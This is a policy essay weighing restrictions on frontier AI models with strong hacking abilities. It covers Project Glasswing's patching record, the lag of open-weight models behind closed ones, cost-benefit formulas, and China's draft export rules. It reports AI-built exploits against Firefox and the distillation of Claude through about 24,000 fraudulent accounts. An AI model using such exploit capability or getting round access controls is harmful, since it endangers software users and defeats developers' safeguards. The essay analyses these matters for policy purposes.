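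In the November numbers, fewer than 1% of the findings had a recorded fix. This makes the programme look worse than it was, because many findings are unchecked and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. In September, only about a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. Of the roughly 2,300 that had been passed on and not withdrawn, the ledger showed about 9% as fixed.

Many findings also turned out to be less serious than Claude had estimated. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, but only one was a real vulnerability. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, nearly eight times the number fixed.

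People were the bottleneck, because Anthropic or an outside firm has to reproduce each flaw and write a report, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Waiting also has a drawback, since the ledger in September included 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

The ledger leaves out most of what Glasswing's partners did. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, points out that the ledger never includes flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the whole programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, but outsiders can't tell from that figure how many were fixed.

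Companies seem to fix flaws quickly in their own code. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release. Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells, used the weaker, generally available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Its users didn't have to wait for a volunteer to fix the flaws. The result also suggests that much of the preparation didn't depend on the restricted model.

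I think the head start helped companies that maintain their own software a lot, but had little measurable benefit for open-source projects run by volunteers. When GLM-5.3 arrived, maintainers had about 2,100 reported flaws that the ledger did not show as fixed, and more than 23,000 findings had not yet entered the ledger.

Even a well-prepared partner remained vulnerable. Mozilla had fixed those 271 flaws in the spring, but Ament and colleagues still got GLM-5.3 to break into six Firefox releases in the autumn. On the most recent ones, the model needed both an unpublished flaw and the fixes that had not yet reached users. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Similar attempts on Chrome, on which the researchers also spent around $100,000, failed.

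Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A change like that may be worth more than any number of individual fixes, because it shortens users' exposure to flaws nobody has found yet. Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will steadily shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting patches to users.

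### What would have happened without the head start

Lambert argued in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. Attacks would have increased faster, but without a sudden jump. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had had no visible effect. Lambert contrasted this view with warnings from April, such as podcaster Rob Wiblin's that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

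I don't think this evidence can support a conclusion about April. GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had been patching for nearly five months, and that head start may partly explain why September was calm. Publishing the weights in April would have given defenders no head start.

A month without a major attack is also weak evidence that a restriction was unnecessary if much of the risk comes from rare disasters. Suppose open access causes 50 units of ordinary harm a month, plus a 1% chance each month of an attack that would cause 5,000 units. The average is 100 units a month, as in the example above. But there is a 96% chance that four months would pass without such an attack, and most observers would then conclude that the restriction had been unnecessary.

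An incident in October showed more clearly how little time defenders have without a head start. Several groups using OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol found the same two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that they planned to deploy the fix before announcing the flaws, but the secret came out more than six hours early. One company that had heard only that something was coming up in PHP found the problem independently that night.

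The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency at first saw no attacks using the flaws. Five days later it listed them as exploited and gave civilian federal agencies until October 29 to fix their systems, according to Lake (2026) in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. The people who found these flaws were trying to get them fixed. If criminals with an open model had found them first, defenders would have had no warning.

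Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit but has not sped up defence. Yang thinks this imbalance may be temporary, because AI could eventually install patches automatically. If that happens, a delay has some value even for organisations that do nothing with it, because attacks would come when defences are better.

None of this gives a figure for A, but the fixes at Mozilla and other partners make it hard to argue that A was zero for Glasswing.

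### Costs to the people shut out

The last premise of the futility argument is that restriction does more harm than it prevents. Some of that harm falls on defenders. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and everyone else had to use weaker models, although Anthropic wrote of an urgent need for as many organisations as possible to strengthen their defences. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng argues that open models make cyber defence easier, and gives the example of Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 while it was under attack.

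Researchers can no longer check what they read. Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld the details in its Glasswing update and asked for trust. Anthropic replies, in effect, that publishing an unpatched flaw endangers the people who use the software. Both points are reasonable, but without those details the public has to judge a restriction largely on figures from the company that imposed it.

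Restrictions can take a model away from customers who use it for work unrelated to security. Enforcement also burdens governments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points to nuclear nonproliferation, which has required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was at least somewhat enforceable because a weapon needs enriched uranium, but model weights have no such physical bottleneck. The essay concludes that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. Restrictions may also change how fast open and closed developers progress, which the formula does not account for.

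The size of c depends heavily on how a model is restricted. Under Glasswing, people who maintain important software still had access to Mythos Preview. The June 12 order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from everyone for 19 days, including defenders who were using them to find flaws, so c was high and A was very likely negative. The premise that restriction does more harm than it prevents seems right for the June order and probably wrong for Glasswing.

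### Two kinds of mistake

Officials who don't know how dangerous a model is can restrict it needlessly or release it too early. Let C be the cost of a needless restriction, and D the net loss from releasing a model that they should have restricted. If p is the probability that the model really is that dangerous, restricting it is the better choice when

p > C / (C + D)

If C is 160 (four months at 40 a month) and D is 480, the threshold is 25%, so officials could be right to restrict a model that is probably harmless. If D were only 40, they would need to be 80% sure that the model was harmful.

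The two mistakes also differ in how far officials can correct them. Officials can lift a needless restriction in a day, although defenders don't get the lost months back. If they release a closed model too early, they can restrict it again, but they can't undo attacks that have already happened. This difference may tempt them to keep a restriction until better evidence comes in, which prolongs the harm to defenders.

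### Expiry dates, reviews and narrower limits

Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists, and will shorten the wait to 30 days in 2028. The deadline gives software companies a reason to fix flaws quickly. A restriction with a known end date could do the same for defenders, who may otherwise put off the work. Officials would also have to make a new case to extend the restriction.

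Choosing the date is harder because estimates of the lag vary so much. I would set it by the shortest credible estimate and allow renewal only if new evidence supports it.

Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3's weights also had a set end date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement. The delay barely inconvenienced Z.ai's users. But fixing a single serious flaw takes two weeks on average, so Z.ai's security partners could hardly have done more than start. Unlike officials restricting a closed model, Z.ai could not extend the delay after the weights were out.

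Another option is to review a restriction as soon as an open-weight model matches the restricted one on the capability that prompted it. In the example, attackers could then cause nearly all the harm despite the restriction, which would still cost up to 40 a month. Keeping it for three more months would cost up to 120, equal to the entire benefit of preparation. The true cost would be a little lower because legitimate users could also switch to the open model.

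A match by an open model should lead to a review of the restriction rather than automatic repeal. Some attackers can't run the open model, and the developer may already have replaced the restricted model with a much stronger one, as Anthropic had by the time GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Waiting for a full match could also be too slow. With the numbers above, a restriction loses money each month once s, the share of the harm that substitutes permit, exceeds half, unless it still allows useful preparation. A rival's closed model with weak safeguards can raise s above half before any open model does.

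Restricting one capability instead of the whole model reduces the cost. Suppose a filter blocks only hacking requests, which lowers the monthly cost from 40 to 10. The filter is easier to get around than a full ban, so e falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The restriction now prevents 24 a month instead of 32, but after subtracting the cost, it gains 14 a month instead of losing 8. Anthropic did roughly this when it put Fable 5 on general sale and kept the unfiltered version for approved users.

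The remaining burden falls mostly on security teams, whose ordinary work triggers filters meant to block attacks. A narrow limit therefore needs a quick way to approve them. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* (Todd) reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing and its verification programme for security professionals into three levels of access. This gives more defenders access without opening the model to everyone, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to write patches.

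## How restriction changes the gap

Restricting a closed model can itself lengthen or shorten the lag, because open developers learn from closed models and compete for the same customers. The formula for the net benefit of a restriction treats the lag as fixed, but an estimate of the lag made before a restriction may be wrong a few months into it.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to one model, the teacher, keeps the answers that pass some check (code that runs, for example), and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. If the teacher answers prompt x with the tokens y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>n</sub>, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

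loss = −[ln p(y<sub>1</sub> | x) + ln p(y<sub>2</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>) + … + ln p(y<sub>n</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>n−1</sub>)]

Here p is the probability the student gives each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token the student gives a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gives a 90% chance adds 0.11. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

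A developer that distils one of its own models into another can use the teacher model's text and also the probabilities it gave to the tokens it did not choose, which provide more information. Outsiders usually get only the text. They learn nothing about a skill if the teacher refuses to show it, and they cannot distil a model without access to it. Restricting a closed model could therefore slow open developers down as well as keep out criminals.

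### The accusations against Chinese developers

Distillation is a normal technique, and closed developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission. In the most detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In early 2025, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026).

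The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable's best outputs to improve Kimi K3. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls. If both accusations are true, it is harder to know how much of Kimi K3's performance came from Fable's outputs, since better chips would also have helped.

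The three companies had not responded publicly to Anthropic's accusation when TechInformed covered it, but their silence is not evidence for or against it. Anthropic can see suspicious accounts and what they asked, but not how a competitor used the answers. It also has a commercial interest in the dispute.

Moonshot had little time to take anything from Fable 5 before launching Kimi K3 on July 16. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about 18 days by then, from June 9 to June 12 and again from July 1. That is long enough to add examples to the last stage of training but far too short to shape the base model. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

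### How much distillation shortens the lag

No sound estimate exists of how much distillation narrows the gap between open and closed models. Each point that distillation adds to open models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shortens their lag by about 26 days, but nobody has published how many points it adds. The figure of 16 million exchanges counts the companies' queries and doesn't measure how much their models improved.

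Takshashila reports that DeepSeek spent $294,000 training R1, while American labs reportedly spend hundreds of millions, and names distillation as one of two reasons for the difference. But the $294,000 excludes the cost of the base model DeepSeek started from, so the comparison greatly exaggerates any saving.

A convincing estimate would need an experiment. Researchers could train two copies of the same student model on the same prompts, one with a closed model's answers and the other with the student's own best attempts. They could then compare the two copies' scores on new tasks. Open developers could do this easily, but they have little reason to publish the result.

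Without such an experiment, there are only judgements. Lambert says in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that distillation helps Chinese developers keep up on benchmarks but is "not a panacea". He expects that changes such as new regulation of distillation will not decide the balance between open and closed models. The speaker on a podcast from Brookings, a Washington think tank, takes a similar view, calling distillation a real problem but arguing that copying alone cannot explain how close Kimi K3 came to the best American models. The speaker gives more credit to Chinese talent and resources.

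GLM-5.3 also suggests that keeping a model away from imitators does not guarantee a long lag. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, yet GLM-5.3 nearly matched its ability to build exploits in less than five months. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise on attacks that a computer could check, a method that does not require another model to copy. GLM-5.3 might have arrived sooner if Z.ai could have copied Mythos Preview's attacks, but nobody can tell how much sooner.

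### Distillation and Kimi K3's hacking results

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on general benchmarks but did badly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set collected from Claude would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few attacks. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with those filters off, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

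If this is right, filters on a closed model protect the public both by blocking attackers and by leaving gaps in what imitators can learn. That would give a government a good reason to prefer filters to a full ban.

But The Decoder inferred its explanation from the scores, and other explanations fit them too. Kimi K3 also trailed on FrontierMath, even though no safety filter stops Claude from doing mathematics. GLM-5.2 did even worse than Kimi K3 at exploits, although its developer, Z.ai, was not among the companies Anthropic accused. Perhaps neither developer had yet trained its model much on hacking.

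The link between distillation and Kimi K3's hacking scores is conjecture, but evaluators could test it. Fable 5's filters also cover biology and chemistry, so a model distilled from it should do unusually badly on questions in those fields too, compared with equally hard questions in physics or law.

### Models that developers hold back

A delay in releasing closed models makes open models look better in most published estimates, because those estimates compare released models. Suppose the best model inside the closed laboratories scores 100 today, the best open model scores 92, and both sides improve by 2 points a month. Closed developers normally release each model one month after finishing it, but a new restriction makes them wait four months. Six months later, the position could be any of these:

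| Situation | Best closed model, unreleased | Best closed model, released | Best open model | Difference between released models | Difference including unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 112 | 110 | 104 | 6 | 8 |
| Four-month wait | 112 | 104 | 104 | 0 | 8 |
| Four-month wait, and open models slow to 1.5 points a month | 112 | 104 | 101 | 3 | 11 |

In the second row, open models seem to have caught up completely, although neither side's abilities have changed. In the third, open developers progress more slowly because they wait longer for new closed models to learn from. The gap between released models has halved, from 6 points to 3, but the gap between open models and the best closed model has grown from 8 to 11. At their new speed, open developers would need more than seven months to reach 112, compared with four without the restriction. A critic who looked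 only at released models would conclude that the restriction had failed.

The first effect occurred in June 2026, when Fable 5 was offline. GLM-5.2 scored nine points lower than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but no customer could use Fable 5 at the time, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best available model was smaller. Kimi K3's ranking also depends on which models are counted. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, notes that Kimi K3 ranked fourth on the same index in mid-July, behind Fable 5 and two configurations of GPT-5.6. If Fable 5 had still been offline and left out of the ranking, Kimi K3 would have been third.

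Outsiders can seldom test unreleased models, so they can only guess whether the gap to those models is growing. A government with early access could measure it, but would need to keep separate records for the models that people can use and the best models that exist.

### Anthropic's training delay

A developer can also delay training, which may slow the closed frontier itself. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

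The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a six-week delay. In the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

According to Lifland, the other five and a half weeks disappear because Anthropic's own research and development continues during the delay, not because rivals take its place. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, describe the same effect for another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use each new model in its own research. During the wait, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only a little worse.

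A waiting period still has more effect than the training delay, presumably because it applies again to every new model. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. All these figures are calculated from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent estimates or observations of actual delays.

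A pause at Anthropic can narrow the gap between open and closed models only if OpenAI and Google release nothing as good in the meantime. If every closed developer stopped improving its models for six weeks, open models would gain at most about 1.6 ECI points on them at the long-run rate. The effect of one company delaying one stage of its work is probably too small to measure.

### Customers who switch

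American companies' use of Chinese AI services surged in June, when Anthropic suspended its models, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. This is the best evidence that a restriction sends customers to open models, but it does not show how many moved because of the suspension. Some Chinese models cost a twentieth as much as Claude Mythos, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had moved much of its AI use to GLM and Kimi because of rising fees. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 that month, which would have attracted customers anyway.

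Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fortune (2026) that the June order was "a great move for China". The R Street Institute asks more broadly whether limiting access to one supplier controls the capability or only who can get it easily.

The effect on the lag depends on whether the new customers help open developers build better models. Some companies that download the weights and run them on their own servers don't help, because they pay the developer nothing and the developer does not see how they use the model. Customers of the developer's own online service provide both money and information about where the model fails.

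Training now relies heavily on practice at realistic tasks, so Lambert expects closed developers to benefit from the many people who use their agents at work every day. A restriction would weaken this advantage if it drove those people away, but would hardly affect it if it only blocked a few hacking requests.

Lambert also expected Chinese open developers to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, and expected this to affect their models three to nine months later. If the trouble began in December 2026, the models would start to fall behind between March and September 2027. Extra revenue from customers who had lost access to a closed model could delay this. The surge in use has been observed, but it is conjecture that the surge would raise revenue, that the revenue would lead to better models, and that those models would shorten the lag.

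Restrictions might also bring new funding to open models. Lambert thinks that governments and large organisations will not want to depend on a few private companies for powerful AI, and will help fund alternatives. For the same reason, Lambert considers a ban on open models above a certain size impractical. Training a strong model costs little compared with running AI services at scale, so another country could train one and publish it.

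### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

The lag would grow quickly if the main suppliers of open models stopped releasing weights. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese developers to close their models, but "the open releases have kept coming" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

The Chinese government has practical reasons to allow open releases. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that these releases help make up for a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Open releases also take advantage of the United States' lack of legal means to regulate weights that are already public. The Atlantic Council writes that open release became explicit state policy in July.

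But officials were worried about the strongest models at the same time. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang concluded in August that Beijing was moving towards three levels of control, with free release of basic models, security reviews for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive ones.

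### China's draft export controls

On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry published a draft list of technologies whose export the government would ban or restrict (商务部, 2026). The list covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and the ministry invited comments until November 15. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict the export of a large model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or has a capability among the top ten in the world.

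Kimi K3 is large enough to qualify, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks high enough. Neither faces a real restriction, because the draft exempts technology that is already public. How strictly it treats a model depends mostly on how the developer supplies it:

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| A new open release | Automatic licence |
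| A website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Deployment abroad of a restricted model whose weights are not public | Restricted |
| Sale of the underlying technology, or a licence to use it abroad | Restricted |

The exemption for online access appears in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an official question-and-answer text, the ministry said that under the automatic licence companies could in most cases export as soon as they had filed. It said it wanted to encourage open-source AI while keeping dangerous technology from hostile groups.

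CNAS was less reassuring in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary, writing that the draft signalled a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. That fairly describes the power the rules would give officials, who would learn of each release from the filing and could later make the licence harder to get.

So far, China has not used the rules to stop the main releases. Companies must register exports while the list is in draft, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by October 22, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). On November 4, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the limit.

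Models with strong hacking skills are a harder case. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. Officials could interpret these entries to cover a successor to GLM-5.3. The rules might then lengthen the lag in hacking, the capability that most worries American officials, without much effect on the lag in general capability. This is conjecture until Beijing publishes a final list and decides a real case.

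There is also little evidence that American restrictions on closed models caused the Chinese draft. The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. 荣 gives more weight to the case of Manus, an AI company that developed its technology in China and moved to Singapore. Manus then agreed to a takeover by Meta, which Beijing blocked. Relations between the two governments may still have influenced the draft. Five days after it appeared, the ministry said it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

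### What a pause or an end to Chinese releases would do

Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3's weights is the clearest observed case of an open developer lengthening the lag on purpose. Z.ai announced the model 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the hold extended the lag to about 143 days, roughly a tenth longer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed GLM-5.3 among the most capable open-weight models in late September, so the hold had not become permanent. Z.ai had taken part in the ministry's talks in July, but no public evidence links the talks to the hold.

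If Chinese open releases stopped entirely, the effect would be larger, but closed developers would still have competition. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and Lambert expects American open models to start regaining users in early 2027. Amazon's Ergo was about 175 days behind the closed frontier on the Progress Index when it came out, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the next American open models have the same lag as Ergo, one of them should reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's level in late February 2027. Without Chinese releases, the lag in general capability might therefore grow from about two months to about six. This is a rough projection from two models, and American developers might also publish less if they no longer had to compete with Chinese developers.
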